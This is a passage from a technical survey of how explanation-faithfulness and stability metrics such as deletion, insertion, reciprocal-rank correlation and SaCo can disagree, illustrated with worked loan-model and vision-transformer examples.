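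Monotonicity correlation, which Nguyen and Martínez proposed in 2020, falls between the two families. Guo and colleagues compute it as the Spearman correlation between attributions and the variance of the model's output when the corresponding features are perturbed. They class it as value-based, but if each step perturbs a single feature, only the order of the attributions matters. The gaps between their values have an effect only when a step perturbs several features, because the metric then adds up those features' attributions before ranking the totals.

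### Metrics that use only the removal order

Deletion removes features one at a time, starting with the most important, and averages the model's output across these steps. If the explanation is faithful, the output falls quickly, so a lower score is better. Insertion starts from a baseline input and adds features, again starting with the most important, and a higher score is better. Region perturbation removes features in the same order as deletion but averages the drop in output instead of the output.

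In the loan example, removing features in order of signed score changes the prediction from 0.66 to 0.46, 0.43, 0.42, 0.48 and finally 0.60. The deletion score is the average of the last five values, 0.478. All four explanations in the table above have this score because their signed order is the same. Insertion raises the prediction from 0.60 to 0.84 and then lowers it to 0.66, for an average of 0.782.

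The deletion score also depends on whether features are ranked by signed or absolute score. By absolute score, late payments come second, and removing them raises the prediction from 0.46 to 0.58. This worsens the deletion score to 0.578, although the attributions are exactly right. The deletion score is best when the features that most support the prediction are removed first, not those that affect it most in either direction.

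Several of the six order-based metrics are close to duplicates. If deletion and region perturbation use the same replacement values and remove every feature, either score can be calculated from the other. In Guo and colleagues' results for the vision model DeiT on retina scans, the two scores sum to between 0.994 and 0.999 for all 15 explainers. A third metric, iterative removal of features, nearly equals region perturbation on the same data. Insertion also has a near-duplicate, because adding features from most to least important produces the same inputs, in reverse order, as removing them from least to most important.

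This last equivalence holds only if both procedures replace missing features in the same way. With images, researchers usually set deleted pixels to zero but insert pixels into a blurred copy.

### Reciprocal ranks and single removals

Chatterjee and colleagues adapted faithfulness correlation instead of using a removal curve. Their metric replaces one feature at a time with a baseline value and correlates the size of the change in output with the reciprocal of the feature's rank:

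$$\mu_F = \text{corr}_i\Bigl(\frac{1}{R_i},\; |f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i})|\Bigr)$$

The reciprocal gives the first feature a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. The paper does not name the type of correlation, but it must be Pearson's, since Spearman's would turn the reciprocals back into ranks and make them pointless.

For the loan example the metric is 0.98, close to the maximum, because the effects (0.20, 0.12, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01) fall off at about the same rate as the reciprocals. Suppose instead that a model has five features, three with equal effects and two with none. Exact attributions score 1 on the value-based version. If the ranking breaks the ties arbitrarily, they score only 0.65 on the rank-based version, because the weights are still 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.2.

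No ranking without ties could do better in that case, so 0.65 is a ceiling. The ceiling depends on the model:

| Effects of five features | Value-based score of exact attributions | Best possible rank-based score without ties |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

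The metric discards the spacing of the attributions, but computing a correlation with the effects requires numbers, so it replaces the original spacing with a fixed one. The ceilings depend on which spacing is used. Guo and colleagues convert rankings into evenly spaced scores, which would raise the ceiling for three equal effects to 0.87 but lower the ceiling for a single dominant feature to 0.71.

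Giving equal features the same rank solves the problem in this example and makes the score 1. But even if the authors' software applies the tolerance inferred for NRC to this metric, the three attributions would count as tied only if they were within about 2.5% of each other.

The ceiling does not distort comparisons between explainers on the same prediction, because it is the same for all of them. Scores for different predictions are harder to compare, since a 0.5 could come from a poor explanation or from a good explanation of a model that relies on many features equally. On credit data, the rank-based and value-based versions still had Spearman correlations of 0.72 to 0.80.

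Reciprocal ranks also put most of the weight on the top of the ranking. In the loan example, swapping income and late payments lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.58, while swapping the last two features lowers it only to 0.97. LIME's explanation swaps income with late payments and loan amount with account age. Its score is 0.55 with reciprocal ranks and 0.76 with the value-based metric.

### Can one explanation be best on every metric?

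Guo and colleagues offer a proof that, under one condition, a single explanation is best on both value-based and order-based metrics, which would make the choice between the two families matter less. They assume that a set of scores exists whose totals correlate with the effects of removal as well as any scores could, for every input and every collection of feature groups. Such scores are optimal on the value-based metrics almost by definition. Under this assumption, ranking the features by these scores is also optimal on all six order-based metrics.

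The proof supposes that a group of features *A* has at least as large a total score as another group *B*, but that removing *A* has a smaller effect than removing *B*. A different explanation could then put the two totals in the right order and achieve a higher correlation on this pair of groups, which contradicts the assumption. So the totals must put every pair of groups in the same order as their effects.

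The three highest-scoring features, for example, have the largest total score of any three, so removing them must have the largest effect. The same is true for every other number of features, which makes the deletion curve as low as possible at every step.

The weak point is the assumption. It requires one list of scores to order every pair of groups correctly, and simple models can make this impossible. Take

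$$f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2) + 0.5\,x_3$$

at the input (1, 1, 1), where removing a feature means setting it to zero. Features 1 and 2 are substitutes for each other, like two guarantors for a loan when one is enough.

| Features removed | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
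| All | 0 | 1.5 |

Removing feature 3 alone has a larger effect than removing feature 2 alone, so feature 3 needs the higher score. But removing features 1 and 2 has a larger effect than removing features 1 and 3. Feature 1 is in both pairs, so feature 2 needs a higher score than feature 3. No scores can satisfy both requirements, so the explanation that the theorem assumes does not exist for this model.

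The theorem's conclusion fails for this model as well, because its order-based metrics prefer different rankings:

| Order of importance | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) | Reciprocal-rank metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.97 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.67 | 1.17 | −0.69 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.83 | 1.33 | −0.28 |

The best order for insertion is the worst for deletion. The first order scores much better than the second on the reciprocal-rank metric, while the two score equally on deletion and insertion. The reciprocal-rank metric is based only on single removals, in which features 1 and 2 appear to have no effect.

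Value-based metrics have the same problem. With one feature removed at a time, the attributions (0, 0, 0.5) have a faithfulness correlation of 1 and an infidelity of 0. With two removed at a time, their faithfulness correlation is −1. The results are reversed for the attributions (0.5, 0.5, 0). So changing the number of features removed at a time can reverse which attributions score better on a value-based metric. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* similarly found that many explainers minimize infidelity for different choices of perturbation.

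#### DeepFaith's results by family

DeepFaith is also an explainer, a neural network that Guo and colleagues trained to produce attributions, partly by imitating the better explanations from existing methods and partly by maximizing the correlation between total attributions and output changes. They tested it on 12 combinations of model and dataset, covering images, text and tables. *Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

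Guo and colleagues modify infidelity, a value-based metric, by replacing its squared error with a correlation, so doubling every attribution no longer changes the result. None of the ten metrics in their tests penalizes attributions for being on the wrong scale.

DeepFaith had the best average rank across the ten metrics on ten of the 12 tasks and tied for best on the other two. Its results on individual metrics were more mixed. The next table shows how many times it came first. The table covers only 11 tasks because the detailed results for one image task repeat those of another.

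| Tasks | Value-based metrics | Order-based metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Images (5) | 5 of 20 | 11 of 30 |
| Text (4) | 2 of 16 | 12 of 24 |
| Tables (2) | 8 of 8 | 10 of 12 |
| All (11) | 15 of 44 | 33 of 66 |

DeepFaith came first more often on the order-based metrics than on the value-based ones, even though part of its training targets the value-based ones. Some of the order-based metrics are near-duplicates that tend to be won or lost together, so the count of order-based wins is weaker evidence than it appears. The tabular results are also unusual. On one of the two tabular datasets, where the task is to predict age groups from health data, all eight competing explainers had a deletion score of exactly 0.875 and a negative faithfulness correlation.

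The same explainer can score well on one family and badly on the other. On one film-review model, DeepFaith was the best of nine explainers on deletion and the second worst on the recast infidelity. On the health data, a version of DeepFaith trained only to maximize the correlation had nearly the same faithfulness correlation as the full version (0.75 against 0.79) but a far worse deletion score (0.44 against 0.03). The theorem covers only perfect explanations, so it does not guarantee that an explainer with a good score on one family will have a good score on the other.

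Across explainers, the Spearman correlation between the published faithfulness correlation and deletion scores, counting low deletion as good, is 0.81 for a transformer model of film reviews, 0.43 for DeiT on retina scans, and −0.03 for EfficientNet on the same scans. EfficientNet's faithfulness correlations all lie between −0.03 and 0.11, so much of their order may be noise.

Kernel SHAP, which estimates SHAP values by sampling, had a monotonicity correlation between 0.95 and 0.99 on all four text tasks. Yet its deletion score was the worst of the nine explainers on one of those tasks and the second worst on two others. The poor deletion scores are more plausible than the nearly perfect correlations, because in these experiments Kernel SHAP used only ten samples for texts of up to 500 words, too few to estimate each word's attribution well.

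### Optimizing the order alone

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) drops the value-based requirement. Its explainer, Ra-NEM, is a neural network that learns to rank the pixels of an image. In each training step, it keeps a random number of the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest with zeros, noise or a blurred copy. Training rewards rankings for which the model being explained still gives a high probability to its original answer. Because the number of pixels kept varies, the network learns an order that works for both small and large sets.

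In the ideal case for this approach, which Møller and colleagues call monotonicity, the best set of ten pixels to keep contains the best set of nine, which contains the best set of eight, and so on. A single order is then the best at every step. They concede that this assumption is arguably unrealistic for many real models, but the training procedure does not depend on it.

For the function with the maximum in it, the ideal case holds for insertion but not for deletion. The best single feature to keep is feature 1 or 2, and adding feature 3 gives the best pair, so one insertion order is optimal at every step. The best single feature to remove is feature 3, but the best pair to remove is features 1 and 2, so no deletion order is optimal at both steps.

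Møller and colleagues tested Ra-NEM and other explainers on four image classifiers with 1,000 photographs, scoring each explainer by its insertion score minus its deletion score. Ra-NEM had the highest average, 0.494. The next highest, 0.455, was for an explainer they could run on only three of the classifiers.

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other explainer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 |
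| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.456 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 |

Ra-NEM came fifth on VGG16. The paper's main hypothesis is that most competing methods query the model again for every image they explain, while Ra-NEM relies on what it learned in training and sometimes focuses on the wrong area.

Ra-NEM learned to optimize the same kind of curve that these scores come from, so its success on them is partly expected. A different test, which measures the share of the image that must be removed before the classifier's prediction changes, gave a similar result. On ConvNeXt, the share was 21% for Ra-NEM, 44% for RISE (which masks random parts of the image) and 53% for Integrated Gradients.

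The replacement values affected the scores considerably. Ra-NEM's score on ConvNeXt was 0.466 when zeros replaced the missing pixels and 0.261 when a blurred copy did. But the order of the three explainers in this comparison stayed the same.

Møller and colleagues state that Ra-NEM's scores give only an order, not how much the classifier's output would fall. They therefore evaluate it only with metrics that test order, and note that faithfulness correlation essentially assumes a linear relationship between attributions and output changes. Because order-based metrics do not depend on the size of the scores, an explanation can be optimal on them and arbitrarily poor on infidelity. SaCo, a metric for vision transformers, takes an intermediate approach by adding score gaps to comparisons of order.

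### Rank non-equivalence

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines conflict between two metrics as rank-non-equivalence. Two metrics are rank-non-equivalent if, for some model, input and pair of explanations, one metric ranks the first explanation strictly higher and the other ranks the second strictly higher.

The value-based and reciprocal-rank versions of faithfulness meet this definition. Suppose the loan model's features have single-removal effects of 0.20, 0.12, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and two explainers give these absolute attributions:

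| Attributions | Value-based correlation | Reciprocal-rank metric |
|---|---|---|
| 0.155, 0.165, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The first explanation puts two large attributions in the wrong order by a narrow margin. The second has the right order but gives almost all the importance to income. The value-based metric scores the first explanation higher, while the rank-based metric scores the second higher.

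Shanklin and colleagues prove the same for infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency keeps only the top features and measures how far the output drops, so a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness removes the top features, so a large drop is good. Their proof uses a model with four features and an output of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

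| Attributions | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency, top two (low is good) | Comprehensiveness, top two (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but it scores worst on the other two metrics. The model outputs only 1 when given just features 1 and 2, compared with 6 when given just features 3 and 4. The model is not unusual, as adding a feature never lowers its output.

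A single constructed case is enough to make two metrics rank-non-equivalent. Two metrics that agree on 99% of real explanations would still meet this definition if they disagreed on the rest. Meeting it shows that the choice of metric can change the result of an evaluation, but how often this happens has to be measured.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the faithfulness metrics they study conflict because the metrics define different quantities. They rewrite eight metrics in a common form that specifies which altered inputs to compare, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the judgements. All eight test whether an explanation's claim about the model's behavior is correct, so the conflict does not come from rival ideas of what faithfulness is. The metrics also do not estimate the same quantity with different errors, so better measurement would not make them agree.

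In their view, the conflict arises because the form of an explanation doesn't specify what it claims. A list of attributions could be meant to predict how much the output will change, to rank the features, or to select the top few. Infidelity tests the prediction, deletion tests the ranking, and comprehensiveness tests the selection. A rank-based metric therefore tests a weaker claim than a value-based one, rather than merely approximating it, and that weaker claim may be all the user needs.

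Shanklin and colleagues' argument explains differences between well-designed metrics better than it explains flaws in metrics. The reciprocal-rank metric, for example, scores a perfect ranking at 0.65 or 0.98 depending on how the model's effects are spaced, and no obvious interpretation of the explanation would justify that difference. Their argument also allows for ordinary measurement problems, such as the choice of replacement values.

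They apply the argument to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. A notice has to give the principal reasons for the refusal but need not say how or why each factor counted against the applicant, so it identifies the main factors without stating how much each one contributed. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a version of SHAP that compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant.

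Shanklin and colleagues show how ranking factors by attribution value can go wrong. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The attribution method divides the joint effect equally, 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

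Ranking factors by their individual effects would fix this case but fail in another. Suppose a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so each has an individual effect of zero, like features 1 and 2 in the function with the maximum.

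## Vision transformers: adding score gaps to pairwise comparisons

Because deletion depends only on the order of the features, an explainer that scores two of them at 10 and 9 gets the same result as one that scores them at 10 and 1. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) objected to this in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* and proposed the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), which compares features in pairs and weights each comparison by the gap between their scores. They designed it for vision transformers, image models that cut a picture into square patches and combine information from different patches using weights called attention.

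They also objected to cumulative removal. In a photograph of an elephant, an explanation might rank the elephant's body first and the sky last. Deletion removes the sky only after everything else, so it cannot show whether the sky matters less than the elephant.

### The algorithm

SaCo needs an image, the model's prediction and a score for every pixel.

1. Sort the pixels by score and divide them into *K* groups of equal size. A group's score is the sum of its pixels' scores.
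2. Replace one group with the image's mean value, leave the rest of the image intact, and record how far the probability of the predicted class drops. Do this separately for every group.
3. For every pair of groups, add the gap between their scores if the higher-scored group had at least as large an effect. Otherwise subtract the gap.
4. Divide the total by the sum of all the gaps.

With the groups numbered from highest score to lowest, the formula is

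$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \sigma_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} (s_i-s_j)}$$

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the score of group *i*, and σ<sub>*ij*</sub> is 1 if group *i* had at least as large an effect as group *j* and −1 if it did not. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose three groups have effects of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and two explainers give them different scores:

| Pair of groups | Order | Scores 10, 5, 4 | Scores 10, 9, 1 |
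|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Right | +5 | +1 |
| 1 and 3 | Right | +6 | +9 |
| 2 and 3 | Wrong | −1 | −8 |
| Total, out of all gaps | | 10 of 12 | 2 of 18 |
| **SaCo** | | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| **Kendall's tau** | | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Both explanations put groups 2 and 3 in the wrong order. The first gives them nearly equal scores, so the penalty is small, while the second gives group 2 a score nine times as high as group 3's. Kendall's tau, which inspired the metric, penalizes both mistakes equally.

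Wu and colleagues considered using the ratio of two scores instead of the gap, but rejected it because researchers often rescale explanations to run from 0 to 1, and dividing by a score close to 0 gives a very large ratio. Rescaling the scores or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change SaCo, so SaCo, like Pearson correlation, depends on the relative spacing of the scores.

### Spacing of scores, order of effects

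SaCo uses the spacing of the scores but only the order of the effects. Statisticians call this kind of coefficient a Gini correlation. If the scores are evenly spaced and there are no ties, it equals Spearman's correlation, so the rank-based version of SaCo is Spearman's correlation. In the example, scores of 3, 2 and 1 would give (1 + 2 − 1)/4 = 0.5, which is also the Spearman correlation between scores and effects.

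Weighting by score gaps solves the problem in Jukić and colleagues' film review example, where reversing the order of the unimportant words made Kendall's tau negative. If the words' effects follow the order of one explanation, the other explanation still has a SaCo of 0.86, because the score gaps between the unimportant words are tiny.

However, the gaps between scores matter only when an explanation gets some pairs right and others wrong. If every pair is in the right order, SaCo is 1 whatever the gaps. Wu and colleagues state as a core assumption that a larger gap in scores should go with a larger difference in effects, but their algorithm does not test this. In the loan example, the explanation that gives income a score of 0.90 and the other features almost nothing has a SaCo of 1 because its order is right. The explanation that narrowly swaps income and late payments has a SaCo of 0.98,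 even though its scores are much closer to the effects and it has a higher faithfulness correlation, which is a value-based metric.

SaCo is also sensitive to noise because it ignores the size of effects. If removing either of two groups barely changes the prediction, a negligible difference between the effects still determines whether the whole score gap counts for or against the explanation. Exact ties count in the explanation's favor, so if no removal changed the model's prediction, every explanation with unequal scores would get a SaCo of 1.

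### The 2024 experiment

Wu and colleagues tested ten explainers on three vision transformers (ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B) and three image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet). Two of the explainers use gradients, four use attention weights, and the other four, including layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), pass the prediction backward through the network to the pixels.

Wu and colleagues compared SaCo with four existing metrics, all of which remove pixels cumulatively in steps of 10%. AUC, AOPC and the log-odds score remove the most important pixels first and track, respectively, the model's accuracy, its probability for the predicted class, and the logarithm of that probability. The fourth metric, which they call comprehensiveness, removes the least important pixels first, unlike the metric of the same name that Shanklin and colleagues analyzed, which removes the top features.

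#### Correlation with existing metrics

For each explainer, Wu and colleagues ranked the images by each metric and correlated the rankings. SaCo's average correlation with the existing metrics was between 0.18 and 0.22, while the average correlation among those metrics was 0.48. They concluded that SaCo may evaluate a complementary aspect of explanations. The result shows that SaCo and the other metrics differ on which images an explainer handles well, but they could still rank the explainers similarly.

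#### Random explanations

A random explanation gives each pixel a score drawn from a uniform distribution. It puts each pair of groups in the right order about half the time, so its expected SaCo is 0. Its measured SaCo was close to 0 on all three datasets, and most real explainers scored above it. On the existing metrics, random explanations did about as well as real ones and beat some of them, including Partial LRP, Transformer Attribution and ATTCAT, which have SaCo values of 0.31, 0.39 and 0.36 on ImageNet.

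A photograph of a linnet illustrates this. Removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9 under all three explanations tried, including a random one, so AOPC was high for all three. Wu and colleagues suggest that removing so much of an image produces an input unlike the training data, so the model's confidence collapses regardless of which pixels are removed first.

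SaCo did not distinguish every real explainer from random, as LRP scored 0.012 on ImageNet and a variant, Conservative LRP, scored 0.016. The fault could lie with the explainers or the metric. The test also doesn't show whether score gaps help, since Kendall's tau or Spearman's correlation would also average 0 for random explanations if the removals were separate.

Another problem with the existing metrics was that their results depended on the order in which pixels were removed. Integrated Gradients was the best explainer on all three metrics that remove important pixels first and the worst on the one that removes them last. It ranked seventh of ten on ImageNet by SaCo.

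#### Ablations and the number of groups

The ablation study varied the explainer and used SaCo to score the results on ImageNet:

| Attention weights used | Without gradients | With gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| All layers | 0.25 | 0.46 |

Adding gradients improved the score more than adding layers did. The study varied only the explainers, so it does not show how SaCo would behave without its score gaps.

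The number of groups, *K*, affects SaCo's results considerably. The best explainer, Transformer-MM, scored 0.60 with 5 groups, 0.46 with 10 and 0.37 with 20. ATTCAT rose from sixth place with 5 groups to second with 20, and the rankings of the ten explainers at these two settings have a Spearman correlation of 0.82. SaCo scores with 5 and 10 groups have a correlation of only 0.61, averaged over explainers and models. Some of SaCo's disagreement with other metrics may therefore be noise or an effect of the grouping.

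### Score gaps or separate removal?

Wu and colleagues attribute the low correlation to both SaCo's use of score gaps and its separate removal of each group. Their experiment cannot show how much each contributes, because SaCo introduces both at once.

SaCo also uses only the order of the drops in probability, while AOPC averages their size. An image on which the model's confidence falls easily will get a high AOPC under almost any explanation, but not necessarily a high SaCo. This could lower the correlation between the two metrics' rankings of images even if they ranked explainers the same way.

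A control to isolate the effect of score gaps should keep SaCo's groups, replacement values and separate removals but ignore the gaps. Kendall's tau between the groups' scores and effects would do this without extra runs of the model. The gaps would explain little of SaCo's disagreement with the existing metrics if tau's correlation with those metrics were also about 0.2, and most of it if the correlation were close to 0.48. Correlating tau with SaCo would show how much the gaps change the ranking of images.

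Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, partly address this question by scoring explainers with two deletion metrics. For the first, they divide each image into 16 patches, delete each patch separately, and take the Spearman correlation between the patches' total attributions and the drops in the model's output. The second is cumulative deletion. Both metrics use only order, so score gaps cannot explain a difference between them. In the published scores for 19 explainers on ResNet-50, which is not a transformer, the two metrics' rankings of the explainers have a correlation of 0.64. One version of Integrated Gradients ranked 15th by cumulative deletion and fifth by separate deletion.

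Changing how features are removed can therefore change how explainers rank, even when score gaps are not used. The 0.64 is not directly comparable with Wu and colleagues' 0.18 to 0.22 because it is based on explainers' average scores rather than scores for single images.

Hesse and colleagues prefer to train the model further on images with a missing patch before applying their metric, so that deletions no longer produce unfamiliar inputs. The resulting ranking has a correlation of only 0.37 with the cumulative one. Filling the missing patch with a blurred or random replacement instead of zeros hardly changes the ranking, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.99 respectively.

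SaCo has no such training step and always uses the image's mean as the replacement. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tried nine replacements on a vision transformer and found that deletion's ranking of explainers depended too much on the replacement to be reliable. SaCo may be less sensitive to this choice because it replaces only one group at a time.

Separate removal has its own weakness because it misses features that can substitute for each other, like features 1 and 2 in the function with the maximum. If each feature is its own group, SaCo gives the scores (0.5, 0.5, 0) for that function its worst possible value, −1. Hesse and colleagues accept a similar limitation in their metric, arguing that any explanation simple enough to be useful has to approximate the model.

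Researchers still use separate removal without score gaps. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which explains vision transformers through parts of objects, reports a rank correlation of 0.94 between each part's claimed contribution and the effect of removing it. The best competing method reached 0.34.

### SaCo since 2024

Šula's (2026) thesis, *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, modifies Transformer-MM with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into more interpretable features. On chest X-rays, endoscopy images and ordinary photographs, the modified explainer improved on the original by 10% to 35% on SaCo, 10% to 43% on faithfulness correlation, and 2% to 11% on pixel flipping, a form of deletion.

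Šula suggests that pixel flipping improved least because it depends mainly on the highest-ranked patches, which Transformer-MM already identifies fairly well. SaCo and faithfulness correlation give more weight to the middle of the ranking. This difference in weighting is another possible reason for SaCo's low correlation with cumulative metrics, and it would apply even without score gaps.

As a control, Šula shuffled the autoencoder's features to remove their connection to visual concepts. The results on chest X-rays were:

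| Explainer | SaCo | Faithfulness correlation | Pixel flipping (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-MM | 0.459 | 0.309 | 93.2 |
| With real features | 0.507 | 0.442 | 83.1 |
| With shuffled features | 0.434 | 0.319 | 96.7 |

Explanations with shuffled features scored worse than the original on SaCo and pixel flipping but slightly better on faithfulness correlation. All three differences were statistically significant. Here SaCo gave the same ranking as pixel flipping, which is order-based, and not the same as faithfulness correlation, which uses attribution values as SaCo does. Šula nevertheless repeats the 2024 correlations of 0.18 to 0.22 as evidence that SaCo evaluates a complementary aspect of explanation quality, without separating the possible causes of those correlations.

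In *Explaining RhythmFormer*, Chen and Nordling (2026) adapted SaCo to regression, where the model predicts a quantity instead of a class. Their model estimates a person's pulse from small color changes in a video of the face. Since there is no class probability, they measure a group's effect as the average absolute change in the predicted pulse waveform. The original SaCo distinguishes a fall in the probability from a rise, but this measure ignores the direction of the change. The adapted version therefore tests how much a group matters, not whether it supports the prediction.

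Chen and Nordling divided the pixels into eight groups and tested four explainers on 141 clips of 12 people. The median SaCo was 0.92 for the best explainer, Beyond Intuition, and 0.84 or 0.85 for the other three. These values are much higher than any on ImageNet, perhaps because separating the face from the background is enough to get the pairs with the largest gaps right. SaCo had almost no correlation with the error in heart rate (at most 0.04 in either direction). They argue that this is acceptable because an explanation can correctly identify what the model relied on even when the prediction is wrong.

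Beyond Intuition had its lowest SaCo, −0.53, on a clip in which the person rubs one eye during 6 of the 160 frames. When Chen and Nordling replaced those frames with neighboring ones, Beyond Intuition's SaCo rose to 0.76, and the scores of the other three explainers also recovered.

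## Stability: changes in value and changes in order

Unlike a faithfulness metric, a stability metric does not test explanations against the model's behavior, so an explainer that gave every applicant the same explanation would be perfectly stable.

A stability result depends on what changes between explanations and how the metric measures the difference. Value-based sensitivity and the rank-based metric of Chatterjee and colleagues differ in both respects.

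### Average and maximum sensitivity

Sensitivity, from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, changes the input. It makes *m* slightly altered copies of the input, explains each one, and measures how far these explanations are from the original:

$$\text{SENS}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\lVert g(x_k)-g(x)\rVert \qquad \text{SENS}_{\text{max}} = \max_{k}\,\lVert g(x_k)-g(x)\rVert$$

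Here *g*(*x*) is the list of attributions for input *x*, *x<sub>k</sub>* is an altered copy, and the double bars mark straight-line distance. Both metrics are 0 for a perfectly stable explainer and have no upper limit. If three copies give distances of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.25, average sensitivity is 0.10 and maximum sensitivity is 0.25. The maximum shows a rare large change that the average dilutes, but it can miss larger changes in copies that were not tried.

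Pereira and colleagues used 20 altered copies of each input, changing normalized features by between 0.01 and 0.05. They also turned each category into a separate feature with the value 0 or 1. Noise of this size can change a 0 to 0.03, a value that no real record has for such a feature.

### Spearman's correlation after refitting the explainer

Chatterjee and colleagues leave the input and the model alone and change the data behind the explainer. LIME, for example, uses a dataset to decide what its altered copies of an input should look like. They fit the explainer once to the original data *D* and once to a noisy version, then correlate the two explanations:

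$$\mu_S = \text{corr}_{\text{Spearman}}\bigl(g(x \mid D),\; g(x \mid D_{\text{noisy}})\bigr)$$

The noise comes from similar records. The method measures similarity with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and reconstructs the record from them. For each record, the method finds the nearest neighbors in the compressed (latent) space and copies the values of a set number of features from them. The numbers of neighbors and copied features control the noise level.

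They preferred this method to Gaussian noise, which requires choosing a variance and does not suit categorical features. Every copied value comes from a real, similar applicant, but the combination may not be realistic. For example, an applicant could be given a neighbor's large loan but keep their own short repayment period.

| | Sensitivity | Rank-based stability |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The input | The data used to fit the explainer |
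| What stays the same | The model and the explainer's data | The model and the input |
| Measure of change | Distance between attributions | Spearman's correlation |
| Best value | 0 | 1 |

Two metrics with such different designs can disagree for reasons unrelated to ranks. Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline uses no dataset, so its rank-based stability is always 1, however much its explanations change with the input. An explainer that gave every applicant the model's average feature importance over the dataset would have a sensitivity of 0, but noise in the data could change its ranking.

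Some of the measured instability of LIME and Anchor may also come from their random sampling. Running each explainer twice on the original data would show how much.

On credit data, the two metrics still had Spearman correlations between −0.60 and −0.86. The correlations are negative because low sensitivity means high stability. Isolating the effect of using ranks would require computing both a distance and a rank correlation for the same pairs of explanations.

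### One pair of explanations, two measures

If a small change doubled every SHAP value in the loan example, Spearman's correlation between the original and new explanations would be 1. The distance between them would be 0.24, the same as the distance between the original and an explanation that scored every feature zero.

A change in the input can scale every attribution by the same factor, leaving the ranking unchanged. For example, logistic regression passes a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped curve to get a probability *p*. A gradient explanation of this model gives each feature its weight multiplied by the curve's slope, *p*(1 − *p*). As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the slope falls from 0.25 to 0.09, so every attribution shrinks by 64%.

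The opposite happens with near-ties. Suppose four features have attributions of 0.50, 0.101, 0.100 and 0.099, and a small change turns these into 0.50, 0.099, 0.100 and 0.101. The distance is only about 0.003, but the second and fourth features have swapped ranks. The squared rank differences add up to 8, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 48/60 = 0.2, and Kendall's tau is 0.

Which result is more useful depends on how people use the explanation. Someone looking at a bar chart of the four scores would see no change, but a lender that reports the top two features as its reasons would give a different second reason.

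Near-ties matter more in long rankings. If one of 20 features always comes first and the other 19, with attributions all close to zero, change order at random, Spearman's correlation averages 0.14. If the top five keep their places and the other 15 change order at random, it averages 0.58.

If two explanations are a small distance apart, features with very different scores keep the same order in both. Two features can swap only if the gap between their scores, *g*, closes, which requires a distance of at least *g*/√2 between the explanations. In the near-tie example, the first feature leads by 0.399, so it stays first in any explanation within 0.28 of the original. The second and third features are only 0.001 apart, so a distance of about 0.0007 can make them tie.

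### Fragile explanations of images

Much of the work on images judges stability by ranks. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, for example, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for changes to an image that people could not see and that altered the explanation but not the predicted class. They measured the change in the explanation with Spearman's correlation and top-*k* overlap, the share of the *k* most important pixels that remain in the top *k*.

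The baseline was random noise that raised or lowered every pixel by 8 brightness levels. On average across 512 ImageNet photographs, this noise left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000 for each of the three explainers tested (simple gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT). Noise designed to change the explanation lowered both measures much further.

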